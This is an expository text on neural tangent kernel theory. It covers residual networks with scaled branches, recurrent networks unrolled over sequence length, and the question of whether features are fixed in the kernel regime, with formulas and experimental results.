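A residual block computes a correction to its input and adds the two together. In the version that Huang and colleagues analyse, the network is

g₀ = √(1/n) A x

g_ℓ = g_(ℓ−1) + α √(1/n) V_ℓ σ(√(2/n) W_ℓ g_(ℓ−1)), for ℓ = 1, …, L

f = v · g_L

The matrix A expands the input to width n, each block has two weight matrices W_ℓ and V_ℓ, and v produces the output. All the weights start as independent standard Gaussian draws, and σ is ReLU. The branch scale α, usually L^(−γ) with γ between 0.5 and 1, controls the size of the corrections. For residual networks, L counts blocks, so this network has 2L + 2 layers of weights.

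The forward pass follows the cosine s between the lists of activities for two inputs of length 1, starting from s₀ = u. The skip path preserves the inner product of the two lists, and the correction adds α² times what a plain ReLU layer would produce. There are no cross terms, because V_ℓ is random with mean zero and independent of everything below it. Each block therefore multiplies the squared length of a list by 1 + α², and the cosine becomes

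s_ℓ = [s_(ℓ−1) + α² κ₁(s_(ℓ−1))] / (1 + α²)

The cosine between two inputs after a residual block is a weighted average of their cosine before the block and the cosine a plain layer would give. For inputs 60 degrees apart, a block with α = 1 raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.554, about half as much as a plain layer would, and a block with α = 0.1 raises it only to 0.501.

The backward pass works the same way. A plain layer multiplies the inner product of the sensitivities by κ₀(s_(ℓ−1)), while a block multiplies it by 1 + α²κ₀(s_(ℓ−1)). The 1 comes from the skip path, and the block's factor can't fall below it, however different the two inputs are.

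The gradients with respect to V_ℓ contribute κ₁(s_(ℓ−1)) to the tangent kernel, and those with respect to W_ℓ contribute s_(ℓ−1)κ₀(s_(ℓ−1)), both multiplied by α², the squared length and the backward factors of the blocks above. Added together, the two terms are K₂(s_(ℓ−1)), the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. Dividing by the value for identical inputs, which is 2Lα²(1 + α²)^(L−1), gives the normalised residual kernel:

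R_L(u) = (1/L) Σ_ℓ ½K₂(s_(ℓ−1)) × Π_(j>ℓ) [1 + α²κ₀(s_(j−1))] / (1 + α²)

The residual kernel is thus an average of L shallow kernels, one per block. Each shallow kernel takes as input the cosine that reaches its block, and the blocks above reduce that kernel's weight in the average. With a single block, the residual kernel equals the normalised kernel of a network with one hidden layer.

### Why the blocks need scaling down

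The original residual networks used α = 1. In the model above, each block then doubles the squared length of the activities, so 100 blocks multiply it by about 10³⁰. *Stable ResNet* (Hayou, Clerico and colleagues, 2020) proved that the gradients of such a network explode in the same way. It also showed that the gradients stay bounded if the sum of the squared branch scales stays bounded as blocks are added. A uniform scale of 1/√L meets this condition, and so does a scale that shrinks from block to block, such as 1/(√ℓ log(ℓ + 1)). Practical networks often get similar protection from small initial weights in the blocks or from normalisation layers that rescale the activities.

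*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proves that if α is fixed, the residual kernel still tends to a trivial limit, at a polynomial rate, after its growth is divided out. The limit follows from the calculation for plain networks. A smaller α makes the cosines approach 1 more slowly, so that κ₀ is about 1 − 3(1 + α²)/(α²ℓ) after ℓ blocks. But a smaller α also reduces the influence of κ₀ on the backward factor. The two effects cancel, so the normalised backward factor is about 1 − 3/ℓ, as in a plain network, and the kernel again tends to 1/4 for every pair of different inputs.

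So the skip connection prevents the collapse only if the total correction, Lα², stays bounded. The table compares the limits that the formula for R_L gives for different choices of α.

| Network | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, or one block | 0.471 | 0.159 |
| Plain, infinitely deep | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Residual, fixed α, infinitely many blocks | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Residual, α = 1/√L, infinitely many blocks | 0.44 | 0.19 |
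| Residual, α = 1/L, infinitely many blocks | 0.471 | 0.159 |

With α = 1/√L, even an infinitely deep network has a kernel close to that of a plain network with two or three hidden layers.

### An infinitely deep network with the kernel of one block

The last row of the table states the main theorem of Huang and colleagues. With α = 1/L, the residual kernel tends to the one-block kernel as the number of blocks grows, and the difference shrinks like 1/L.

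In the formula, each block changes the cosine by an amount of order α² = 1/L², so all L blocks together change it by only about 1/L. The product of the backward factors is also within about 1/L of 1. Every block therefore contributes almost the same shallow kernel, ½K₂(u), and the average over the L blocks stays close to it.

In *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* (2024), Belfer, Geifman and colleagues extended the theorem to every γ above 0.5 and proved that convergence is uniform over all pairs of inputs. At γ = 0.5, the total correction Lα² stays at 1 and the limit is a different kernel.

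The result depends on which weights gradient descent trains. Huang and colleagues keep A and v at their initial values to simplify the analysis. *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks* (Tirer, Bruna and Giryes, 2020) derives the kernel with every layer trained, which adds one term for A and one for v. If α = 1/L, both terms tend to a multiple of u, while the combined contribution of the blocks shrinks like 1/L. If all the weights have the same learning rate, the limit is therefore a linear kernel, which can fit only linear functions of the input. Keeping the one-block kernel in the limit requires freezing A and v or giving the blocks a much larger learning rate.

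Huang and colleagues tested the residual kernel, with up to 2,000 blocks, on the same two image tasks in which the plain kernel lost accuracy with depth. Like the plain kernel, the residual kernel fitted every training image, but its test accuracy hardly changed with depth, whether γ was 1 or 0.5.

Accuracy differed slightly between depths. On aeroplanes and ships with 2,000 images, the kernel with γ = 1 was most accurate at two blocks, then lost a little accuracy and levelled off from about nine. With γ = 0.5 it was most accurate at about 15 blocks and then stayed level. These depths fit the formula, in which each block can be affected by the other L − 1 only through their corrections, whose total size is (L − 1)α². For γ = 1 this is (L − 1)/L², which is largest at L = 2 and then falls towards zero. For γ = 0.5 it is (L − 1)/L, which is already 0.93 at L = 15 and stays below 1. In both cases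 accuracy was highest about where the kernel differed most from that of one block, so a little composition seems to have helped.

Huang and colleagues conclude that their theory partly justifies the advantage of deep residual networks over deep plain ones. They acknowledge that it does not explain why practical residual networks often generalise better as they get deeper, since an infinitely deep residual network has the same kernel as a network with one block.

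### How much width the proofs require

Skip connections also make it easier to prove that training succeeds. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent brings the training error of a sufficiently wide network to zero, for smooth activations. With N examples and L hidden layers, and leaving out factors that depend on the data, the width they require is of order

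- N⁴ × 2^(O(L)) for a plain network
- N⁴ × L² for a residual network with a branch scale proportional to 1/L

The difference comes from how errors grow across layers. At finite width, the first layer's kernel differs slightly from its infinite-width limit. In the analysis of plain networks, each further layer can multiply this error by a constant greater than 1, so the error grows exponentially with depth, and the width must be exponentially large in depth to keep it small. In a network with L residual blocks, each block multiplies the error by only 1 + c/L for some constant c, so the total factor is at most e^c at any depth.

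This doesn't show that plain networks need exponential width. Du and colleagues say that careful initialisation may avoid the exponential width for ReLU networks, and they cite a concurrent proof by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song that requires a width of order N³⁰L³⁰ for plain ReLU networks. That width is polynomial but impractically large. Even the better bound for residual networks requires about 10¹² neurons per layer for 1,000 examples, before counting the factor for depth. All these results concern only training error.

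The bounds of Huang and colleagues show a similar contrast for the kernel at the start of training. The theorem they quote for plain networks requires a width proportional to L⁶ to bring the empirical kernel within a fixed fraction of its limit, while their own theorem for residual networks requires L^(2−2γ), ignoring logarithms. At γ = 1, the required width no longer grows as a power of L. They checked this on networks of width 500 with 5 to 300 blocks, drawing 500 random networks at each depth, and the kernels closely matched the theoretical values.

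### Smoother predictions from the same function space

At moderate depths, the residual kernel gives smoother predictions than a plain kernel of the same depth. Tirer and colleagues fitted both kernels to a few points on a circle and measured roughness by the size of the fitted curve's second derivative. The residual kernel's curves were smoother, especially with α = 0.1. Going from 5 to 15 nonlinear layers made the plain kernel's curves clearly rougher but hardly changed the residual kernel's curves with α = 0.1. Making α much smaller than 0.1 did little more to smooth the curves.

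Tirer and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks outside the kernel regime, with a width of 500, standard initialisation and common optimisers. With α = 0.1, the residual networks gave much smoother curves than plain ones, while with α = 1 the difference was smaller and depended on the optimiser. They suggest that this smoothness may explain why residual networks generalise better. This explanation would require the true function to be smooth too.

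The kernel's behaviour at small angles helps to explain the roughness. For two inputs a small angle φ apart, measured in radians, the normalised kernel is about 1 − cφ. The larger c is, the more sharply the kernel peaks at each training point. Belfer and colleagues calculated this slope for networks without biases:

- c = L/(2π) for a plain network with L hidden layers
- c = (1 + α²L) / [2π(1 + α²)] for a residual network with L blocks, training the blocks only

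At 100 hidden layers, the plain kernel has a slope of about 16. The residual kernel's slope tends to 0.32 if α = 1/√L and to 0.16 if γ is above 0.5. A kernel with a single hidden layer also has a slope of 0.16, and adding blocks never takes the slope below that. By this measure, skip connections can keep a deep kernel from becoming rougher than a shallow one, but they don't make it smoother.

Skip connections also don't change which functions the kernel can represent. Belfer and colleagues proved that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the residual kernel decay like k^(−d) with the frequency k, at any fixed depth. Plain tangent kernels and the Laplace kernel, which falls exponentially with the distance between inputs, have the same eigenvalue decay. These kernels therefore have the same function space, though with different norms. Belfer and colleagues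 also point out that the smoother curves of Tirer and colleagues are still only piecewise smooth, as this function space would suggest.

Shallow networks without biases can't learn odd frequencies of 3 or higher, and the deep residual kernel can reproduce this defect. If γ is above 0.5, the residual kernel without biases approaches the kernel of a network with one hidden layer as blocks are added, so its eigenvalues at those frequencies shrink towards zero. A deep plain kernel doesn't have this problem.

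Belfer and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a real network with 50 blocks, α = 1/50 and no biases on sine waves around a circle. Training time grew roughly as k² for both odd and even frequencies k, but the odd ones took much longer. In the kernel, adding biases or choosing α = 1/√L removes this imbalance.

The branch scale also affects universality, the ability to approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Hayou and colleagues proved that the infinitely deep residual kernel is universal on the sphere, even without biases, if the scale is 1/√L or decreases from block to block with a finite sum of squares. The scale 1/L also keeps the gradients bounded, but without biases its one-block limit can't be universal because it misses the odd frequencies.

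### Keeping accuracy and gaining accuracy

Belfer and colleagues compared kernels with trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. The networks were fully connected, with a width of 2,000. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with depth counted in hidden layers or blocks.

| | 5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, plain | 58.3 | 54.3 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Kernel, α = 1 | 58.3 | 55.9 | 54.2 | 51.4 |
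| Kernel, α = 1/√L | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Kernel, α = 1/L | 58.2 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 57.5 |
| Trained network, plain | 52.3 | 41.1 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| Trained network, α = 1/√L | 53.6 | 52.1 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| Trained network, α = 1/L | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |

As the theory predicts, depth harms the plain kernel most, harms the kernel with α = 1 somewhat less, and barely affects the other two. On photographs of house numbers, the plain kernel's accuracy fell from 74 to 21 per cent between 5 and 100 layers, while the kernel with α = 1/√L stayed at 78. In a 2021 preprint of the same paper, Belfer and colleagues also averaged accuracy over 90 small datasets. The plain kernel's average fell from 85.5 to 80.9 per cent, while that of the kernel with α = 1/L stayed near 85.5.

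The trained networks show a similar pattern, but the fall in the plain network may be partly because it was poorly optimised. Belfer and colleagues used a constant, very small learning rate without momentum. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau had successfully trained plain networks of depth 300 on handwritten digits.

On CIFAR-10, all four kernels perform about equally well at five layers, and none improves noticeably with more layers. The residual kernel therefore explains why adding blocks doesn't hurt performance, but not why it helps.

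Scaling the residual branches can help a good deal in practice. Hayou and colleagues trained convolutional residual networks at depths of 32, 50 and 104. As depth increased, accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photographs, rose from 75.1 to 77.4 per cent with decreasing branch scales and from 74.0 to 75.1 per cent without scaling. On TinyImageNet, a harder set, it rose from 63.0 to 66.6 per cent with scaling and from 62.8 to 65.3 per cent without. The gain on CIFAR-10 was only a few tenths of a point. Scaling thus helped most in the deepest networks, though the unscaled networks also improved with depth.

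The kernels in the same paper did not improve appreciably with depth. Hayou and colleagues applied random-feature kernels to CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images. With decreasing branch scales, accuracy was 48.7 per cent at depth 50 and 48.8 per cent at depth 1,000, while without scaling it fell from 50.1 to 17.9 per cent. Scaling preserved accuracy at great depth, but the unscaled kernel was better at depth 50. These kernels came from fully connected networks, so the comparison with the trained networks isn't exact, though the accuracy of kernels from scaled convolutional networks changed just as little between depths 112 and 202.

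Stronger guarantees for residual networks in the kernel regime don't identify a role for depth either. Tirer and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training, but only for smooth activations. Lai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks*, proved this for ReLU, uniformly over all inputs and training times. A wide enough residual network therefore has nearly the same test error as regression with its kernel throughout training.

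Lai and colleagues then asked what happens if the labels contain random noise. If the true function lies in the kernel's function space and training stops at the right time, the squared error shrinks with the number of examples N like

N^(−d/(2d−1))

where d is the dimension of the input. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions in that space. If training continues until the network fits the noise, it generalises poorly. That conflicts with the common observation that networks can fit noisy data and still predict well, and Lai and colleagues investigate whether a strong signal relative to the noise accounts for the difference.

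The number of blocks doesn't appear in the rate. Depth can change its constant, but the exponent depends only on how fast the eigenvalues decay, which is the same for plain and residual kernels at every fixed depth. Belfer and colleagues likewise conclude that the kernel only partly explains the success of residual networks. They suggest that the rest may come from easier optimisation, or may arise because real, finite-width networks don't behave like their kernels. A third possibility is that the two kinds of kernel differ more in convolutional networks.

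## How does a recurrent network become a kernel?

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weights at every step, whereas plain and residual networks have separate weights in each layer. At infinite width, for sequences of equal length, a recurrent network still has the same tangent kernel as a deep feed-forward network that has separate weights and receives a new input at each layer.

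### Sequence length as depth

Let x₁, …, x_T be a sequence of T inputs, such as successive readings from a sensor. In *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*, Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020) derive the kernel of a simple recurrent network. Without biases, and with the usual scaling for ReLU, the network with one recurrent layer is

h₀ = 0

g_t = √(2/n) W h_(t−1) + U x_t, and h_t = σ(g_t), for t = 1, …, T

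f = √(2/n) v · h_T

The hidden state h_t is the list of the n neurons' activities after t steps. The recurrent weights W multiply the previous state, the input weights U multiply the new item, and the output weights v map the final state to the output. The entries of W, U and v start as independent draws from a standard Gaussian.

Unrolling the network means writing out its steps one after another, as a chain from h₁ to h_T. Each step acts as a hidden layer, so a sequence of 100 items produces a network of depth 101. Unlike an ordinary deep network, the chain takes in a new input and uses the same W and U at every layer.

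Sharing the weights breaks the usual proof that a limiting kernel exists. In a feed-forward network, one can hold the lower layers fixed and treat the next layer's weights as fresh random numbers. Each weighted sum then has many independent terms, so its distribution is Gaussian. But in a recurrent network W has already helped to produce h_(t−1), so holding h_(t−1) fixed changes the distribution of W. One also can't widen the layers one after another, because they all share W. Instead, one can work out the distribution of W given its products with the earlier states, which determine W in a few directions and leave it random in all the others. Alemohammad and colleagues build on general theorems of this kind by Yang, whose method for arbitrary architectures includes the recurrent network as a worked example.

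### Comparing two sequences

Take a second sequence x′ of length T′. Let C(t, t′) be the covariance, over random draws of the weights, between a neuron's weighted sum at step t of the first sequence and the same neuron's weighted sum at step t′ of the second. Let q_t and q′_t be the variances of these sums within each sequence, and let c(t, t′) be the correlation, C(t, t′) / √(q_t q′_t′). The forward pass is then

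C(t, t′) = x_t·x′_t′ + √(q_(t−1) q′_(t′−1)) κ₁(c(t−1, t′−1))

The first term compares the current inputs and the second compares the hidden states. At the first step of either sequence there is no earlier state, so only the first term remains. Within a single sequence κ₁ equals 1, so q_t is the sum of the squared lengths of all inputs up to step t.

In a recurrent network, C(t, t′) can be nonzero for any two steps because both use the same W and U, whereas in a feed-forward network only neurons in the same layer are correlated.

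The backward pass starts from the output weights and compares the sensitivities of the output to the weighted sums:

B(T, T′) = κ₀(c(T, T′)), and B(t, t′) = κ₀(c(t, t′)) B(t+1, t′+1)

If the two steps lie at different distances from the ends of their sequences, B is zero. One list of sensitivities has then been multiplied by the transposed matrix Wᵀ more times than the other, and each multiplication by a large random matrix turns the list almost perpendicular to its previous direction.

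The gradient with respect to W is a sum of T contributions, one per step, because every step uses W. The inner product of the gradients for two sequences therefore contains T × T′ terms. Only the pairs of steps at the same distance from the end survive. If the second sequence is longer by τ steps, the recurrent kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σ_t B(t, t+τ) C(t, t+τ) + √(q_T q′_T′) κ₁(c(T, T′))

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The last term comes from the output weights and is the random-feature kernel. The formula compares sequences of different lengths directly, without padding the shorter one with zeros.

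### A two-step example

Suppose each sequence consists of two vectors of length 1. The two sequences' first vectors are 60 degrees apart, and their second vectors are at right angles.

- **Forward:** C(1, 1) is 0.5. At the second step the inputs contribute nothing, so C(2, 2) = κ₁(0.5) ≈ 0.609. The variance there is 2, which makes the correlation about 0.305.
- **Backward:** B(2, 2) = κ₀(0.305) ≈ 0.599, and B(1, 1) = 0.667 × 0.599 ≈ 0.399.
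- **Sum:** the two steps contribute 0.399 × 0.5 ≈ 0.200 and 0.599 × 0.609 ≈ 0.364. The output weights contribute 2 × κ₁(0.305) ≈ 0.971. The total is about 1.535.

For two identical sequences the kernel is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the normalised value is 0.307. Reversing the order, so that the right angle comes first, raises this value to 0.324. The kernel therefore depends on order, and a match near the end counts for slightly more.

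Sequences of different lengths show the alignment more clearly. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors. The kernel between the one-item sequence (a) and the sequence (b, a) is 1.82, but between (a) and (a, b) it is only 0.45. The network's output comes from the last step, so (a) is much more similar to a sequence that ends with a than to one that begins with a.

### Sharing weights makes no difference

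Alemohammad and colleagues then consider a network with untied weights, whose matrices W and U are drawn anew for every time step. They prove that, for sequences of equal length, this network has the same kernel as the recurrent network with tied weights.

An untied network has T separate recurrent matrices, and each adds one term to the kernel sum, which compares the two sequences at the same step. A tied network has one matrix that contributes T² terms, but the backward pass removes the T² − T terms that compare different steps. The remaining T terms follow the same recursions as in the untied network.

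Alemohammad and colleagues checked this in simulation with 50 random signals of length 5. As the width grew, the kernels of tied and untied networks approached the same limit at similar rates.

Weight reuse, the defining trait of a recurrent network, therefore has no effect in the limit. In the kernel regime, an infinitely wide matrix has room to learn something different at each step, so reusing it does not force the network to apply one rule at every position, which might otherwise be a useful constraint.

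The same argument also works for sequences of different lengths if the untied network's matrices are numbered backwards from the output, because the kernel only compares steps at the same distance from the end.

Reading the output at several steps matters more. In *Enhanced Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernels for Non-Time-Series Data*, Alemohammad, Balestriero and colleagues (2020) derive kernels for networks that sum the outputs from every step. If each step has its own output weights, the kernel is the sum of the recurrent kernels for the first item, the first two items, and so on. If all steps share their output weights, the comparisons between different steps no longer vanish. Tied and untied recurrent weights then give different kernels, because only tied weights make the states at different steps resemble each other as the forward formula describes.

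### Tests on 56 time-series datasets

Alemohammad and colleagues tested the recurrent kernel on 56 classification tasks from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. They used each kernel in a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. They also trained finite recurrent networks, including a gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose gates control how much of the old state carries over to the next step.

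| Classifier | Mean accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent kernel | 80.15% | 2.38 |
| Gaussian kernel | 78.15% | 2.89 |
| Plain NTK | 77.74% | 3.00 |
| Polynomial kernel | 77.69% | 3.46 |
| Trained GRU | 69.50% | 4.21 |
| Trained simple network, identity initialisation | 63.08% | 5.21 |
| Trained simple network, Gaussian initialisation | 55.98% | 5.86 |

The recurrent kernel beat the plain NTK by 2.4 percentage points. The theorem on untied weights rules out weight sharing as the cause. The remaining architectural difference is that the recurrent kernel takes in the data one item at a time. But its advantage may have little to do with time, because the follow-up paper found that recurrent kernels also outperformed a range of baselines on 90 datasets that aren't time series.

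Tuning may also account for part of the gap. The search covered 900 combinations of initialisation settings for the recurrent kernel, 540 combinations of settings and depths for the plain NTK, and 18 settings for the Gaussian kernel. All the recurrent kernels had a single recurrent layer, so the experiment doesn't show what stacking several would do.

The comparison with trained networks is weaker still. Alemohammad and colleagues chose datasets with fewer than 1,000 training examples because kernel methods soon require too much computation on larger ones, and they acknowledge that finite recurrent networks usually need more data. The networks had at most 500 neurons per layer, and training stopped if validation accuracy did not improve for five passes through the data. The GRU seems hardly to have trained on some datasets, such as one of fish outlines, where it scored 24 per cent and the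 kernel scored 90. Yet it beat the kernel on roughly three datasets in ten, sometimes clearly, as on a set of lightning recordings (77 per cent against 62). The averages show that the recurrent kernel is a good classifier for small datasets, but they aren't evidence that it describes or surpasses recurrent networks trained on plenty of data.

Alemohammad and colleagues also predicted the next value of a noisy sine wave from segments of varying length. The recurrent kernel was more accurate than the other kernels, which needed the segments padded with zeros, and its advantage grew as the lengths varied more. It was also more accurate than the other kernels on Google's share price, but using the previous day's price as the prediction was more accurate than any of the kernels.

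### Early and late inputs

A recurrent network unrolled over a long sequence is a deep network, so the choice of initial weights matters as much as it does in other deep networks. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how sensitive the kernel is to small changes in the input at each step, using random sequences of length 100. At the usual variance scale of 2, the sensitivity was nearly the same at every step. A slightly smaller scale made the kernel respond mainly to the last inputs, and a slightly larger one mainly to the first.

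This is because, in the formula, each step multiplies what remains of earlier inputs by half the variance scale. The search on the UCR datasets covered scales from about 1.80 to 2.16. Over 99 steps, the lowest scale shrinks the first input's contribution by a factor of about 40,000, and the highest enlarges it by a factor of about 2,000.

Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that, with suitable settings, the kernel can detect long-term dependencies. A flat sensitivity curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an input x_t affects the kernel both through its inner product with the other sequence's input and through its own length. The effect of its length persists because q_t adds up squared lengths, but the effect of the inner product fades because every later step multiplies it by the slope of κ₁, which is κ₀ and is below 1.

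Consider two sequences of ten inputs of length 1, with each input at right angles to its counterpart in the other sequence. Under the recursion, introducing a slight overlap in the last pair changes the kernel roughly 15 times as much as introducing the same overlap in the first pair. So even at the balanced setting, the kernel preserves the size of an early input better than its direction.

### Short memory in linear recurrent networks

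Without an activation function, the bias towards recent inputs has an exact formula. Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, analyse a network in which h_t is simply the weighted sum g_t. Its output at step t is a weighted sum of past inputs,

y_t = L₀x_t + L₁x_(t−1) + L₂x_(t−2) + …

where L_j is the influence of an input j steps ago. A wide enough network can produce any such list of influences over a fixed number of steps, and so can a one-dimensional convolution, which learns the L_j directly. The two differ in how easily gradient descent changes each L_j.

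Emami and colleagues prove that, in the kernel regime, the recurrent network trains exactly like a convolution that assigns a fixed weight ρ_j to each delay. If a is the variance scale of the recurrent weights, and the input and output weights have variance 1, then

ρ_j = j a^(j−1) + 2a^j

A linear network is stable only if a is below 1, and ρ_j then shrinks exponentially at long delays. With a = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, ρ₀ is 2 and ρ₁₀ is about 0.0002, so training changes L₁₀ about 10,000 times more slowly than L₀ for the same error. For a fixed number of training steps, an input's influence therefore falls exponentially with its age.

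They tested this with a task in which networks had to repeat an input after a delay. As the delay increased, the test error of a recurrent network with 1,000 neurons rose similarly to that of the weighted convolution, while the error of an ordinary convolution barely changed.

A short memory can help when training data are scarce, because favouring recent inputs reduces the effect of noise. On recordings from 52 neurons in a macaque's brain during a reaching task, the recurrent network explained 60 per cent of the variation in one direction and 43 per cent in the other after training on 4.5 minutes of data, compared with 59 and 39 per cent for the ordinary convolution. With all 51 minutes, the bias towards recent inputs became a slight disadvantage, and the convolution explained 66 and 60 per cent, compared with 65 and 59 per cent for the recurrent network.

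Some memories are out of reach of the kernel regime altogether. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, study a network in continuous time whose task is to keep a running total of its input that fades like e^(−ct). Without recurrent connections, the neurons' activity fades at rate 1. Let r be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the initial recurrent matrix, with r below 1 for stability. They prove that the target lies in the kernel's function space only if

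1 − r < c < 1 + r

The initial random matrix sets a range of timescales, and training in the kernel regime can only mix them. With r = 0.5, the network can learn memories that last up to 2 time units, but a memory of 5 units (c = 0.2) has infinite norm, so the network must change its recurrent weights substantially to learn it. In simulations with 250 neurons, the relative change in those weights grew as the target's timescale moved outside the permitted range.

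Emami and colleagues' weights give the same threshold. Over an unlimited past, a memory that fades like b^j has squared norm Σ_j b^(2j)/ρ_j, which is finite only if b is less than √a. For a large random matrix, √a is the largest absolute eigenvalue.

Bordelon and colleagues found that, outside the kernel regime, gradient descent creates the missing timescale. When the weights start small, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves to the value the task requires.

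### Training guarantees and sequence length

The recurrent kernel describes training only if it stays constant. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that it changes by an amount of order 1/√n over all of training if the smallest eigenvalue of H is positive. Their proof requires an activation with a smoothly changing slope, so it doesn't cover the ReLU kernel they used on the UCR datasets. Its bounds also grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

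Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already avoided exponential growth for ReLU networks of finite width. Their network produces an output at every step, and they train only W. They prove that gradient descent, or its stochastic version, reaches any desired training error if the width exceeds a certain polynomial in

- the number of training sequences
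- the sequence length T and the size of the output
- 1/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between the first inputs of any two sequences
- the logarithm of the inverse of the desired error.

The number of training steps is also polynomial in T. This is difficult to prove because the same matrix acts T times, so a signal could grow or shrink exponentially in T. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that with ReLU and a variance scale of 2 this is very unlikely, both at the start and while the weights remain close to their initial values. They didn't try to optimise the polynomials, so the theorem gives no usable width. It also concerns only the training data. They argue that memorising examples can be a goal in itself for a recurrent network, as many of its tasks involve memory.

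A guarantee for new sequences came in Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?* Their targets are functions in which the output at step j is a sum over earlier steps,

F_j = Σ_(i<j) Φ_(i→j)(x_i)

where each Φ_(i→j) is a small network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The function may differ for every pair of positions. If the activation is a polynomial of fixed degree, the number of examples needed is polynomial in T. For activations such as tanh it is about T to the power log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted excess error. Previous bounds grew exponentially with T when the recurrent weights could amplify a signal. The number of examples depends only logarithmically on the width, so the result applies to networks with far more weights than data.

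The proof begins by replacing the network with its linearisation. It also explains how one matrix can learn separate rules for separate positions. The hidden state changes as the network reads, so the same word produces a different state at step 3 than at step 7, and gradient descent can adjust the network's response to one state without disturbing its response to the other. The theorem on untied weights is the infinite-width version of this fact.

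Each term in these targets depends on a single earlier input, so no term can represent a word whose meaning changes with the word before it. Allen-Zhu and Li note this limitation and suggest that gated networks might overcome it. They also point out that their bound worsens with T because the hidden state accumulates noise, which makes each new input less significant.

### Gated and state-space models

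Gated recurrent networks, such as the GRU and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), long ago replaced simple ones. Alemohammad and colleagues left kernels for gated networks to future work. Yang's theorem covers neuron-by-neuron gates because each is a nonlinear function of several weighted sums, so a standard LSTM has a limiting kernel at the start of training. The theorem doesn't establish whether that kernel retains more information or classifies better than the simple network's kernel.

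Some newer language models, including state-space models such as Mamba, return to nearly linear recurrence because the computation per item doesn't grow with the length of the text. The results on linear networks are therefore relevant to these models, but their gates depend on the input, which the theory of Emami and of Bordelon doesn't cover.

Research on these models has focused more on avoiding the kernel regime than on computing kernels. Liu and Gu (2026), in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, study a model whose state is a matrix. At each step the model shrinks the old state by a gate α_t, partly erases what is stored under the current key, and writes a new value with strength β_t. They argue that, under the standard initialisation, keeping a very wide model stable requires a learning rate so small that training becomes lazy. They derive different scaling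 rules for each group of weights, intended to keep the features changing at any width. When they trained language models with these rules, the best learning rate for a narrow model also worked for wider ones, unlike under standard scaling.

The gates also complicate the kernel itself. In this model α_t and β_t are single numbers shared by all neurons. Each depends on one random weighted sum, which stays random however wide the model becomes. The law of large numbers makes the kernel of a simple recurrent network independent of its random initial weights, but it doesn't average out the randomness in these gates.

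## In what sense are the features fixed and random?

All the kernels described so far are averages over neurons whose weights hardly change during training. Critics of the theory conclude that a network in the kernel regime works with fixed, random features. A feature here is any quantity computed from the input and then combined with others to produce the output. If the critics are right, the theory leaves out the common explanation that depth helps because upper layers use what lower layers have learned.

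### The argument

1. In the kernel regime, the trained network equals its linearisation. Apart from the initial output, this is a weighted sum of the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which act as the network's features.
2. These features depend only on the input and the initial weights, so the random draw of the weights settles them before training begins.
3. Depth changes the formula that turns random weights into features, but it doesn't make the features depend on the training data.
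4. Training chooses only the coefficients θ − θ₀. Each layer's features depend on the initial state of the other layers, and not on anything those layers have learned since.
5. Any benefit from depth must therefore come from the starting similarity between inputs, if the deep kernel happens to suit the task better than a shallow one.

The first step holds only under the conditions for the kernel regime, and the next two follow from the definition of a gradient. The fourth is easiest to check with one hidden layer. Write the output as (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼaⱼ, where aⱼ is the activity of neuron j and vⱼ its output weight. If training changes these by Δaⱼ and Δvⱼ, the output changes by

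(1/√n) Σⱼ (vⱼΔaⱼ + Δvⱼaⱼ + ΔvⱼΔaⱼ)

The first term is the change in the hidden layer's activities multiplied by the initial output weights. The second is the change in the output weights multiplied by the initial activities. The third is the product of the two changes. In a wide network the first two terms are of order 1, while the third is only about 1/√n, and the linearisation drops it. Both layers still learn, but the linearisation calculates the effect of each layer's changes with the other layer at its initial state, so the layers influence each other only through their shared training error.

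The individual features vary with the random draw of the weights, but at infinite width every draw gives the same kernel, and therefore the same similarity between inputs.

Halverson objects that such a network learns no features, because only the frozen kernel appears in the equation for its outputs. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, likewise conclude that a fixed kernel can't capture how practical networks reorganise their internal representations.

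### Random features, tangent features and hidden activations

Discussions of fixed features often mix up three things. The table describes them for a network with one hidden layer.

| | Definition | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | σ(wⱼ·x), at the initial weights | fixed by design, since only the output weights train |
| Tangent features | σ(wⱼ·x) and vⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x, at the initial weights | fixed if the linearisation is accurate |
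| Hidden activations | σ(wⱼ·x), at the current weights | each moves by about 1/√n |

With 10,000 hidden neurons and images of 784 pixels, there are 10,000 random features and 7.85 million tangent features.

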